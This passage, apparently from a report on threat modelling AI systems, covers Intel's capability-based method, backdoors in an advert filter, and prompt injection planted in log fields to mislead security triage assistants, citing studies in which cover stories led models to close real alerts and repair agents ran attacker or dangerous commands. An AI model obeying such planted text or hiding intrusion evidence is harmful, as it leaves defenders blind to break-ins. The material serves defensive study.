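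Capabilities also pass from one asset to another that depends on it. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes to the training data can influence the model, but does not fully control the weights that training produces. Similarly, an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to an input can influence the output. Information can leak in the opposite direction because models memorise some of their training data, so someone who can only query a model may still be able to inspect the dataset indirectly. Capabilities also pass between models when one model's output becomes another's input, as when a second model screens the first one's answers.

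In the alert assistant, an intruder who writes a log entry can make arbitrary changes to that entry. The entry is part of the input, so the intruder can contribute to the input and influence the verdict. The intruder has less control at each step, but the possible loss grows from a worthless line of text to a break-in that nobody investigates, so a weak capability can still pose a large risk.

What an attacker can do to an asset also depends on the stage of the model's life. A training program has to read its dataset but not write to it. If engineers give it read-only access, someone who breaks into the training system can spoil that training run but can't corrupt the stored data for later ones. Many companies also save copies of conversations for future training. If a separate process does this after the user has received an answer, tampering with the copy can't change the answer, though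 a thief could still read the copy.

### Matching attackers to attacks

The team first draws up what Intel's researchers call the adversary footprint, a list of what attackers could do to each asset. For each stage of the system's life, the team lists the assets present, reviews the weaknesses its existing security work has found, and records the capability each weakness would give an attacker. This lets specialists work together without sharing all their knowledge. A hardware engineer may find that an electrical fault lets someone briefly alter a model's weights. The engineer can record that capability without knowing any attacks on AI, and an AI specialist can use it without understanding the fault.

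The team then adds the models and data it gets from suppliers. Assuming that attackers once had full control over all of them would rule out almost every product, so Intel's method lets a team assume less if it writes down a reason, such as records of how the supplier made the asset, the supplier's reputation, or wide use and study of the asset by others. These reasons vary in strength. Wide use, for example, is weak evidence against a backdoor, because thousands of people can use a model without ever typing the trigger. Writing the assumption down lets colleagues challenge it and lets other product teams that use the same model reuse it.

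Separately, somebody breaks each known attack down into the minimum capabilities it needs. This work doesn't depend on any particular product, so many companies could share the result. Software then compares the two lists. If F is the footprint and R is the set of requirements for one attack, both written as pairs of an asset and a capability, the rule is:

The attack is in scope if, for every pair (a, r) in R, F contains a pair (a, c) where c equals or implies r.

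Intel has built a program that automates the comparison. If any requirement has no match, the attack is out of scope and the program reports which requirement failed. If all requirements match, the program lists the weaknesses that supply each capability, and the team chooses its controls.

The researchers describe this as the first "bottom-up" way to model threats to AI. Others had already started from assets. The Zurich group published its asset-centric tool in 2024, and *ASTRIDE* (2025), which presents a tool for modelling threats to agents, lists another asset-centric model, STRIDE-AI. Intel added the finer scale of capabilities and the rule for comparing them.

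### A backdoor in an advertising filter

The main worked example is an image classifier that keeps extremist adverts off a website. An attacker wants the classifier to pass any advert that carries a faint pattern. This takes a backdoor, and the attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the inputs.

Intel's method identifies the minimum access an attacker needs by comparing four ways to corrupt the training data. An attacker could publish a dataset that already contains the pattern and hope that the company uses it. An attacker inside the company's network could add the pattern to stored images. In both cases the changes must be limited, because a reviewer might notice anything obvious. An attacker who has compromised the software that varies images just before training can make arbitrary changes, because companies rarely save or check those temporary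 copies. Finally, an attacker could submit ordinary-looking images to a system that collects new training data from the public. This requires only the ability to contribute, with no access to the company's computers, so a team that recorded a stronger requirement would miss the easiest version of the attack.

The second requirement concerns the use of the backdoor. The attacker must be able to put the pattern on an advert and submit it.

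| Capability over training data | Capability over inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | Make limited changes | In scope |
| None: the company accepts no outside images | Make limited changes | Out of scope, because no backdoor exists |
| Contribute | None: the attacker cannot buy advertising space | Out of scope, because nobody can trigger the backdoor |
| Inspect | Make limited changes | Out of scope, because reading the data does not alter it |

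Blocking either requirement is enough, so the company can choose the cheaper one. Blocking the one in the third row is less secure, however, because the backdoor remains in the model and starts to work as soon as the company sells the attacker an advert. The company can also leave both requirements in place and limit the attack's effect. The researchers suggest checking the classifier's answer against a second model or another source of information, which may cost less than retraining.

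### A document-search system and a coding agent

Enterprise RAG is an open-source design for a system that uses RAG to answer employees' questions from company documents. The system stores text from files, email, chat and technical databases as numerical codes in its own database. Employees log in through an authentication layer, and filters named LLM Guard check the text before the system builds the prompt and after the model answers.

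Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list seven key assets: the company's documents, the model that produces the codes, the database, the language model, the data used to adjust it, the employees' questions and the answers. They find possible weaknesses in the gateway that handles requests, in the filters and in access to the database. They then work through a jailbreak, in which an attacker must write a specially worded question, get it past the filters and receive the unfiltered answer. They conclude that the documents and the database are well protected but a clever prompt could get past the filters, so the company should concentrate on the filters.

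Intel's own rules imply a more worrying case. The system indexes email, so an outsider, who has complete control over the text of any message they send, can contribute to the document store. If a later question retrieves that message, the outsider also contributes to the input and influences the answer. Login checks on the database don't prevent this, because the company's own software files the message. The diagram and summary table include poisoned data, and the table recommends validating new entries, but the worked analysis follows only the jailbreak. The conclusion that the document sources are well protected seems too optimistic for a system that indexes email from outsiders.

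The second example, Automated Rust Assistant, is an agent that writes, compiles and debugs programs in the Rust language and saves the results to a company's code base. In the researchers' scenario, the agent tries to add a package (a piece of ready-made code) from the company's private collection. If it specifies the package's name but not its location, the build software may fetch a malicious package that an attacker has published under the same name in the public collection.

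The attack requires a change to the project's list of packages, a build, and knowledge of the internal name. The analysis assumes an attacker must be able to make the change and run the build, but the agent already has permission to do both, so an attacker needs only to influence its output with a misleading request. The agent could also leave out the package's location by accident, and then the attacker would need only a package with the right name waiting in the public collection. A footprint that records only attackers' powers can miss this, so a team should also record what the agent can do to each asset. The researchers' suggested controls, which include software that always forces the use of the private collection and human approval for changes to the package list, work in either case.

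Both examples use less of the method than one would expect. The enterprise RAG example uses "contribute" for fake data, but otherwise the analyses mostly record whether someone can read, write or execute, and "execute" isn't one of the nine capabilities. The coding agent's credentials and command-line access don't fit any of the eight asset types, so a team analysing an agent would have to add such assets itself.

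### Errors the matching rule allows

The matching rule can also combine the capabilities of unrelated attackers. Suppose that only employees can add to the alert assistant's training data and only outsiders can alter the alerts it reads. The footprint contains both capabilities, so the rule puts a backdoor in scope even though nobody can carry it out alone. Intel's researchers tell teams to consider attackers with different levels of access and to keep the results for each level separate. But their published procedure stores only the asset and the capability, and the comparison does not check who holds each capability.

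This error is on the cautious side, since an employee might work with an outsider, but it could fill the list with attacks that need several people and draw attention away from those one person could manage. A team can avoid it by labelling each entry with the attacker who would have that capability and running the comparison separately for each attacker. It can then add runs for any groups of attackers it thinks might cooperate.

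A more dangerous error appears when a team applies the backdoor example to a language model. The example requires that the attacker can make limited changes to the inputs, which made sense for the advertising filter because the attacker supplied the entire image. An intruder who controls one log entry can only contribute to the alert assistant's input. Contributing does not imply making limited changes, so under the rule the backdoor would be out of scope. Yet the intruder could write the trigger in that log entry, and the assistant would read it. For a language model, the minimum is the ability to contribute to both the training data and the input. A team that copies the published entry without correcting it would be falsely reassured.

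The rule also determines only whether an attack is in scope, not how hard it is or how much damage it would do. If fifty attacks are in scope, the team still has to estimate the likelihood and loss for each to decide which to deal with first.

### Which starting point is best?

Intel's researchers argue mainly against starting from attacks. With a catalogue such as ATLAS, a defender picks one attack and checks at each step whether the product would allow it. The defender must repeat this for every attack, and must be able to see into every system involved. A company that wants to check ten products against fifty attacks needs 500 separate analyses. Under Intel's method, the company writes ten footprints and obtains fifty descriptions of attacks, and software makes the 500 comparisons. When a new attack appears, the company adds one description.

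The saving is plausible but smaller than these numbers suggest. Each footprint takes longer to write than a single attack analysis, and it goes out of date whenever the product changes. A new attack may also use something nobody thought to record. For example, a footprint written before a company connected its model to outside tools would probably omit tool descriptions, which attackers can now use to insert instructions into the model's input.

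*Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?* (Shostack, 2014) objects to starting from assets for a different reason. Shostack argues that assets don't lead directly to threats, so a developer who has listed the assets still needs another method to find out what could go wrong. His example is a retail bank, where the obvious asset is money, which really moves only in the general ledger. But nearly every system the bank runs can reach the ledger, including the website, the card systems and the programs that calculate tax. Listing every route to the money therefore produces a model of the software, and takes more work than drawing the software in the first place.

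The word "asset" is also ambiguous. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Assets, Again* distinguishes things the owner wants to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones to something else. A list of what the owner wants to protect can leave out the other two. Shostack + Friends Blog's *The Asset Trap* discusses the hackers who got into US government networks through the software supplier SolarWinds. News reports raised concerns about nuclear secrets and vaccine data. Shostack guessed that the best prize was the keys that mail servers use to sign email, because a thief could use them to forge messages from officials that pass every check. Few organisations would have listed those keys as assets.

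The security consultant Gunnar Peterson, whose review Shostack quotes, defends starting with assets at banks, hospitals and other firms whose main business isn't software. Peterson argues that more of the staff can discuss accounts and confidential data, and that the resulting threats are easier to connect to business losses. Shostack agrees about the connection to losses but concludes that the best starting point depends on who is doing the work. People who know the software should start there, while a consultant advising senior managers may have to start with what the business could lose financially. The second edition of Shostack's textbook is due in February 2027 with two new chapters on language models, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling*. Its table of contents, in *Supplemental materials for Threat Modeling*, still puts models and diagrams before threats.

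Intel's method addresses part of this criticism. Its definition of an asset explicitly includes stepping stones. For example, to steal encrypted personal data, an attacker must be able to inspect both the data and the key, so both are assets. The fixed list of asset types also prompts teams to include things that would be valuable mainly to attackers, such as test results. The catalogue of attack requirements provides the link from assets to threats that Shostack found missing.

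Shostack is right on the most important point, though, because the footprint depends on weaknesses the team has already found through its existing security work, which for many teams means diagramming the software. Someone who started with only the eight asset types would have nothing to enter beside them. Intel's method is better understood as a second step that works out what known weaknesses mean for AI.

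### A medical assistant, from diagram to goals

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, show what a team gains and loses by starting from the software. They model a medical assistant that plans how to answer a question, fetches the patient's records, consults a translator and a medical knowledge base, and has a language model write the reply. Their diagram of the system contains five external entities, seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and eight trust boundaries.

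They apply STRIDE to each element. In their examples, two of the six categories apply to an entity, three to a data flow, four to a data store and all six to a process. The whole diagram therefore has up to 10 + 99 + 16 + 42 = 167 combinations of element and category to consider, any of which may contain several attacks. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat-modelling methods, lists this growth in combinations among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with its dependence on a good diagram and its lack of any built-in ranking of threats.

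The diagram shows where to put controls. Nagaraja and Bahsi find prompt injection both in the flow from the user to the website and in the model itself. Security staff could filter text at the website, and data scientists could train the model to refuse bad instructions. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that these two groups often work separately. Intel's list has a single entry for inputs, so it would not show how the work is split between them.

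The diagram's scope is a weakness, however. Nagaraja and Bahsi use a finished model from a supplier and rely on the supplier's contract to address poisoning of its training data, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A contract may provide compensation, but it doesn't remove a backdoor from a model that advises on medicines. Intel's method would at least require the team to record and justify its assumptions about the supplier. The study also assumes that the model's outputs are trustworthy, so it leaves out wrong medical advice that no attacker caused.

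The same researchers later moved towards assets. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) object that threats found component by component are "usually abstract and vague", which makes their likelihood and impact hard to judge. They reorganise the threats around three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and making the service unavailable. Each goal essentially targets a business asset and the security property it needs. For each goal they draw an attack tree, a diagram of the steps that lead to it. Some steps are alternatives, and others must all succeed.

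The researchers use the trees to rank risks. They score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A wrong diagnosis of a critical illness scores 20 (4 for likelihood and 5 for impact), corrupted advice on medicines 16, an unauthorised procedure 12, and a mix-up between two patients' information 9. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, which they plan to ask doctors and security specialists to check. The change of approach fits Shostack's experience as a consultant that assets come up when people discuss risk, after someone has found a problem in the software.

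Attack trees can also add degrees of difficulty to Intel's yes-or-no rule. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) gives each step an exploitability score, which is higher for easier steps. The combined score is the highest one if the attacker can choose between steps, and the lowest one if every step is necessary, because the hardest step limits the attack. Intel's requirements for an attack are all necessary steps, while weaknesses that give the same capability are alternatives. A team could therefore score the weaknesses in its footprint and use the scores to rank the attacks in scope.

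It should not copy the whole scoring system, though. When an attack has a preparatory stage, Nagaraja and Bahsi adjust the difficulty of the next step according to whether most of the ways to prepare are easy or hard. They count a tie as hard, which lowers the estimated risk, although they call it conservative. In their example, an attacker has two easy ways in, and the company makes one harder. The resulting tie cuts the next step's score from about 2.8 to 1.6, although the attacker can still use the other easy way in.

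Intel's researchers say that defenders will do best by combining the approaches, and suggest using catalogues such as ATLAS to identify the capabilities each attack needs. For the alert assistant, the team could diagram the software to find where outsiders' text gets in, record what that text lets outsiders do to each asset, and use the catalogue to see which attacks become possible. The team would then use the value of a correct verdict to decide which attacks to deal with first.

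Nobody has yet measured whether Intel's method works better than a simpler one. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report no trial with users and no count of the threats their method finds or misses, whereas the Zurich group watched seven people use its tool. Jedrzejewski and colleagues note that the field has no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. Intel's central claim would still be fairly easy to test. Several teams could analyse the same system by different methods, then receive descriptions of attacks published after they had finished. Researchers would time how long each team took to decide whether the new attacks applied and check how often it was right.

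## Security analysts' assistants that read logs written by attackers

The alert assistant works near the end of a chain of software. Servers, laptops and network equipment record events such as logins, web requests and program starts. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects these records and checks them against detection rules. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert, and someone must decide whether to close it or pass it to a more senior analyst. Security teams call this first decision triage. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, put the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, most of them harmless.

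Security teams usually use language models only at triage, because the models are slower and more expensive than rules. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company of 200 people whose systems recorded about 422,500 events a day. Detectors turned these into 4,732 signals, and ordinary software combined the signals into 85 alerts for the model.

The software around the model adds background to each alert and its log lines, such as who owns the laptop involved. The model then returns a label, a written summary or a recommended response. If the assistant is an agent, it may also carry out the response. Closing an alert is the riskiest of these outcomes because nobody may ever look at the alert again, whereas escalating a harmless one takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time.

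### The attacker writes part of the evidence

Outsiders choose much of the text in a log. When a browser asks for a web page, it sends the page's address and a "user agent", a line of text that identifies the browser, and the server may record both unchanged. Login systems record the username someone typed, even if no such user exists. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) calls using such fields to attack a language model "log-substrate prompt injection". The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the logging system.

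An intruder's text reaches the log automatically because security logs are meant to record suspicious requests, whereas an applicant who hides a sentence in a CV must hope that a model will read it. One request can also contain both the attack and the text meant to hide it, so a company that discards the text may discard evidence of the break-in.

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the security company LevelBlue's research team, SpiderLabs, describes two tests from August 2025 in which text in a single log field led a language model to give a false source address in its summary without mentioning the change. The field was the user agent of a web request in one test and the username of a failed login in the other. A third test used a failed Windows login. The documentation gave a limit of 20 characters for the username, but Windows recorded 120 characters there and another 120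 in the domain field. The resulting summary attributed the login to an unrelated payroll computer.

LevelBlue at first withheld the third test, then named Microsoft as the vendor and reported its reply that the issue did not meet the threshold for immediate servicing. The report to Microsoft concerned the length of the two fields, and a strict limit would have closed only one of many attack routes. Companies that feed Windows logs to a model therefore have to deal with the problem themselves. The tests were single demonstrations on models that SpiderLabs did not name, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

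An accurate log can still contain false information, because it records what visitors write in their requests. Designers can easily miss this danger by assuming that logs are trustworthy. *NLLog* (2026), which presents a tool that rewrites logs in plain language for analysts, makes this assumption and excludes attackers who alter logs, insert fabricated entries or suppress logging.

### A threat model for the alert assistant

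Suppose the defence team draws up a threat model before switching on the assistant. The attacker is an outsider who can reach the company's public website and login page. This attacker guesses that a language model reads the logs but has not seen the model's instructions. Pandey and Bhujang assume much the same attacker. The table uses Intel's scale to describe what an attacker can do to each asset.

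| Asset | What it needs | What the outsider can do | Result if the attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence (alerts and log lines) | Integrity, availability | Contribute entries and choose the text in some fields | A false explanation sits beside the real signs of a break-in |
| Verdict | Integrity | Influence it | The assistant closes a real alert |
| Summary | Integrity | Influence it | An analyst checks the wrong machine or overlooks the attack |
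| Authority to close alerts and open tickets | Authorisation | Influence its use | The assistant's own credential serves the intruder |
| Confidential telemetry (names, addresses, gaps in detection) | Confidentiality | Nothing directly, but read some of it if the output leaves the company | The intruder learns what goes unnoticed |

The first trust boundary is inside the log entry, between the fields the web server records, such as the time and source network address, and those the visitor supplies, such as the page address and user agent. Once software joins these fields into a single line of text, the line doesn't show who supplied which part. The second boundary separates the log from the operator's instructions inside the prompt, where nothing enforces it. The third is between the model's output and the ticket system, where ordinary code can enforce it, for example by refusing to close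 certain alerts.

An assistant may fetch more text as it investigates, which adds more boundaries. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima planted instructions in the reply that an attacker's web server sends when an agent looks it up. An assistant that checks a suspicious address this way gives the attacker a chance to send it instructions.

The team also has to find out which fields reach the model, since software along the way may shorten, re-encode or drop them. For this reason, Seymour traced attacker-written fields through a real company's pipeline in *Poisoning the SOC*, work from Salesforce that appeared at DEF CON in August 2026. Seymour names four effects to plan for: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, an assistant that cannot finish its analysis, and tool calls that the attacker directs.

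An analyst can also leak confidential telemetry by following bad advice. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, some manipulated summaries contained advice to report the incident to an email address that belonged to the attacker. Anyone who followed it would have sent the attacker what the defenders knew.

The worst outcome for an assistant that can only close alerts and open tickets is that it labels a real break-in to the payment system harmless. A needless escalation at least brings in a person who may notice the mistake. For *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft project at the same DEF CON, Wilson built a triage agent and altered one piece of evidence per trial. A single field that the attacker controlled could change the verdict while the agent's written reasoning stayed coherent, so a wrong verdict still looked well reasoned. Wilson therefore advises teams to monitor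 silent closures first.

### Forty-eight tests of one assistant

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often such attacks work on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They tested 48 conditions, combining four classes of attack, four levels of defence and three tasks (labelling a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response). Each condition used 200 synthetic entries, 120 of them malicious, and each malicious entry carried injected text in one field.

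The first class of attack was a blunt command to ignore earlier instructions. The second was a false claim of authority, such as text that appeared to come from a senior member of the security team. The third imitated the prompt's structure so that the log seemed to end and an official conclusion seemed to follow. The fourth added a misleading prefix to a plain-text instruction to make it look like encoded data, so it did not test real encoding.

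Blunt commands never got the model to label a malicious entry harmless, under any defence. Without a defence, false claims of authority succeeded for 68% of malicious entries (82 of 120). The fake encoding failed in every condition for every task. These failures also serve as a rough control because they show that the model could recognise the attacks when the injected text had no effect.

All three defences marked each field with tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. One did nothing more, another also used a filter to remove suspicious phrases before the model read them, and the third had no filter but forced the answer into a fixed form. The average success rate over all attacks and tasks fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the fixed form. Half of the attack classes almost never worked, and an attacker has no reason to use those, so the next table also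 gives the success rate of the best attack in each case.

| Defence | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations | Average of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Marked fields | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

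Fixed answers have the lowest average but no clear advantage against an attacker who picks the best method. Each rate has a margin of error of about seven to nine percentage points, so the last two rows are nearly level for summaries and recommendations. For labels, simply marking the fields did best.

A defence can help with one task and not another because the attacks work in different ways. Marking the fields cut the success rate of false claims of authority from 68% to 15% for labels, presumably because the tags let the model recognise that a visitor wrote the text claiming to come from the security chief. It helped much less against imitated structure in summaries, which still succeeded 75% of the time, because that attack forges the kind of marker the defence relies on. The phrase filter removed many of the forged markers and cut that rate to 27%, but it gave no measurable further help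 with labels.

Fixed answers made labels worse. With them, false claims of authority succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 15% with marked fields alone, a gap too large to be chance. The restriction applies only to the output, so the model has already read the claim. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a choice between two labels pushes doubtful cases towards "benign", but elsewhere they describe three labels, including "suspicious", so the cause remains unclear. This result is a reason to test a defence on each task the assistant performs.

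### Why summaries fail more often than labels

Summarising a log entry involves more decisions than labelling it, because the model also has to choose which facts matter, what to leave out and how strongly to express its doubts. Injected text can affect any of these choices. With no defence, imitated structure changed only 17% of labels but spoiled 96% of summaries. In one case, a log entry contained an obvious attack on a database, but the summary described routine traffic.

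Part of this gap could come from the scoring. A label counted as a failure only if it was "benign", while a summary failed if it left out the attack, accepted the injected instruction or concluded that the activity was harmless. Pandey and Bhujang also counted labels that the attack had only softened, but these stayed below 8% in every condition, so a broader test for labels would not have closed the gap.

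Most of the spoiled summaries did not explicitly describe the entry as benign, so a monitor that searches for that word would miss them. The scoring could also miss the attack that SpiderLabs demonstrated, because a summary that correctly reports a break-in but gives the wrong source address does not omit or soften anything. Such a summary still sends the analyst to the wrong computer.

### How far one small model can be a guide

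These rates come from an old model, synthetic logs and an assistant without tools. Real software may cut off a long field or add clutter that hides the injected text. But a real attacker might learn from failure and try again, which the attacker in these tests could not do.

The number of log entries in the prompt also matters, but Pandey and Bhujang's assistant handled each entry separately. Emerging Evaluations Project tested a log summariser that used RAG, with five small open models and 2,250 runs. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of runs overall, but in 60.4% when the collection held ten entries and one was poisoned. When one of 50 entries was poisoned, it reached the model every time, but the attack never succeeded. In two of the other conditions, the search step did not fetch the poisoned entry, so the zero success rate there does not measure the model's resistance.

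A company should not count on the volume of its logs to dilute an attack, because triage passes the alert assistant only one alert and the few log lines around it, much closer to ten entries than to thousands.

Older research is a poor guide to which attacks to expect. Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simple simulator based on earlier published results. It predicted that blunt commands would hide 92% of malicious entries from an undefended assistant, but they hid none from the real model. A team that tested only this well-known attack would conclude that its assistant was safe.

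### A plausible story works better than a command

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues reported much higher success rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (July 2026). They tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The attacks tried to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output, and succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting the injected text across several entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would miss it, worked 76.4% of the time. Filters, firmer instructions and output checks together cut successful attacks by about 90%. The 8.4% that still succeeded remain a concern because an intruder can make a dozen attempts in a minute.

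Agents that repair computer systems can act on a believable but false explanation in a log, even when they don't follow standard injection prompts. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues sent faulty requests to three test applications to plant text in their error logs. The text gave a believable cause for the errors and a harmful "fix", such as installing an old version of a program with known weaknesses. Agents running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adopted the fix in 90% of 180 trials. The rate was lowest, at 82%, on a hotel-booking system where the text could travel only in web addresses, which garbled it. Ten standard injection prompts, each tried three times in the setting that had been easiest for the attacker, never worked.

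*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as cloud-repair agents in April 2026. The benchmark contains 32 attacks, each tried five times per model. When their instructions allowed them to fix problems, the models issued the attacker's exact command in between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. When told only to report problems, most models never issued it, but Llama still did in 30% of trials.

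Sonnet never issued the attacker's exact command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials. It never did so with harmless logs, so the attacker's logs still affected it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued a dangerous command in 15.6% of the attack trials, and in more than half of these it was the attacker's exact command. It also issued dangerous commands in 18% of the trials with harmless logs, so it could do damage even without an attacker. Both models noticed most of the injected text, but they sometimes issued dangerous commands even after noticing it.

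Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, although both caught the same text when Shah removed the log formatting around it. Realistic timestamps, service names and references to company procedures apparently make an attack look like normal work.

Four months later, the security company Tenet misled Sonnet 4.6 with a different attack. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet's researchers sent a web request that the internet company Cloudflare blocked and logged. The request's user agent resembled a security scanner's finding. A coding agent then "fixed" the finding by changing the records that direct the victim's web and email traffic. The attack worked 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. Attacks on the same model thus succeeded 0% of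 the time in one test and 90% in another, so a benchmark score applies to a particular combination of model, software and attack. Tenet reported the problem to Cloudflare and two other platforms, which, according to its researchers, acknowledge that they cannot close the underlying gap at their end.

Nakajima found that the analyst's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. The agents searched a compromised computer for signs of intrusion, and the attack tried to make them report nothing. When the prompt set out the steps and required an exact output format, the attack's success rate was between 0% and 12% across four models. With looser prompts, it reached 100% on one of them. This seems to conflict with Pandey and Bhujang's poor result for fixed answers, but they imposed the form after the model had answered. Nakajima's prompt gave both the format and a fixed procedure in advance,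 so the benefit may come from the procedure as much as from the format.

### What holds for current models

The most recent test, by Canale in November 2026, includes Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models. Standard injected instructions did not make Gemini 4 close any extra alerts. Canale then had another model write cover stories for the fields an attacker controls, such as a program's file path or the reason given for using a special privilege. The attacking model saw only the verdict and could try again. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 attack alerts with no injected text, and the first cover story got it to close 4 of the other 24. Further attempts added none. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, was much easier to fool. Of the alerts it had not already closed, it closed 22% after the first story and 56% within eight attempts.

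Blunt commands fail against models from gpt-4o-mini to Gemini 4, at least when the task is to reach a verdict. Believable claims still work, though less often on the stronger model. Pandey and Bhujang's ranking of the attacks holds up well, but their exact rates should not be applied to current systems. It is still unclear whether their finding about summaries holds for newer models, because Canale tested only verdicts on Gemini 4. A designer should treat summaries as the weaker output until someone measures them on a current model.

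The earlier risk calculation used a guess that an injected log entry has a 10% chance of doing harm per attempt. Canale's result of four successes in 24 cases can replace that guess with a rate of about 17%, which would raise the yearly risk from €100,000 to about €170,000. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%, which gives a yearly risk of €50,000 to €370,000. Even the lowest figure is about six times the €8,000 risk from the flood of junk alerts, so the false verdict still ranks first.

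### Mistakes without an attacker's help

An assistant can also miss attacks when nobody tries to deceive it. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common kinds of triage agent, all using the same model, on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs. The best of the five missed 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. When an agent's searches found nothing, four of the five kinds dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if an empty result proved that nothing had happened. Asking an agent to review its own answer usually made the results worse. One kind corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

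The researchers built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others.

AIDA's 3.1% miss rate is weak evidence of how it would handle more varied attacks, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts, or 2.2%, although nobody would have known this pattern in advance. That such a simple rule could separate the alerts also makes the failures of the other five agents more striking.

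### Protecting the verdict

Under the threat model, the first boundary to address is the one inside each log entry, between fields written by different parties. Software should record who wrote each field and keep that information visible through to the analyst's screen. Ordinary code can copy the time, source address and machine name from the log into the ticket, where the model cannot change them. With such a ticket, an analyst would have seen the true address in all three of SpiderLabs' tests.

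Pasquini and colleagues went further and hid the attacker's text from the model. Their defence finds the fields that outsiders can write and replaces the contents with neutral names such as "User 12". It blocked every attack they had tried. The loss of usefulness was negligible, because repairing a server rarely depends on what a visitor typed. But security triage often depends on that text. An attack on a database may be visible only in the web address the attacker sent, and hiding the address would leave the assistant unable to judge the attack. A security team could still hide some fields, such as the usernames in a burst of failed logins, where the number of attempts matters more than the names.

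Pandey and Bhujang recommend having the model cite which of the fields it must read support a harmless verdict. Code can then check who wrote those fields. If the only support is a visitor's own explanation, the alert should stay open. If the explanation mentions an approved repair, software can look for the approval in the company's records, which an outsider cannot edit.

Independent evidence helps because an intruder rarely controls all of it. Canale's full system linked signals from different sources to the people and machines involved, so one attack often raised several alerts. Gemini 4 was the last stage of the system, and the cover stories targeted seven attacks. They got Gemini 4 to close an alert in two cases, but each attack had another alert that the intruder's text could not affect, so no attack lost all its alerts. Seven attacks is a small sample, and even if a third of such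 attacks could succeed, a test of seven would show no successes about one time in seventeen.

The system also limited which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close the rest only if it reported at least 90% confidence. In three simulated runs, the detectors found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of what the model decided. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new runs, it lost 4 of 23. In an earlier test where it could close any alert, Gemini 4 lost 12 of 39 detected attacks. It also had weaker evidence in that test, so the limits do not explain the whole difference. The limits also cannot help when the detectors miss an attack, and the full system detected only 17% of attacks of the kinds that Canale had kept out of the tuning.

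Least privilege is necessary here, but it protects a different asset. Nakajima found that a restricted role stopped an agent from running an intruder's commands but did not stop it from hiding evidence or blaming a harmless program. The assistant needs permission to close alerts to do its job, and an intruder wants to exploit that same permission.

The remaining control is to require a person to confirm the assistant's verdict that an alert is harmless, which is practical only if the team reserves it for valuable assets. Suppose the assistant closes 3,000 alerts a day and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 100 hours a day, but if 60 concern the payment system, checking only those would take two hours. Emerging Evaluations Project warns that review can become a formality when analysts must approve machine-written summaries under pressure. The reviewer should therefore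 see the original log fields before the model's summary and have enough time to disagree with it.

The team can also reopen a random sample of the other closed alerts. Over several months, this would give the company its own estimate of how often the assistant closes alerts about real attacks. It is a poor way to catch an intruder, because a 5% sample has only a one-in-twenty chance of including any particular false closure.

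## Poisoned training data and poisoned reference documents

Poisoned data can sit for months without any visible effect, whereas a sentence planted in a log does its damage within minutes, when the assistant reads it. Someone might plant a trigger in a set of training examples in January, the company might train its alert assistant on them in March, and an intruder might use the trigger in October. The data lost its integrity in January, but the assistant's verdicts look normal until October, when the first loss occurs and few people remember where the examples came from.

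Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the dataset the most critical asset of any AI system, because the model's rules come from it. A risk assessment should split the data into three assets, since different people can write to each. Pre-training data is the huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, that a model learns to predict in the long first stage of training. Fine-tuning data is the set of chosen examples used in a shorter, later stage, such as old alerts with their correct verdicts. The document store is the collection the finished model searches using RAG.

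| Asset | Who can add to it | Who would notice | How to undo the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
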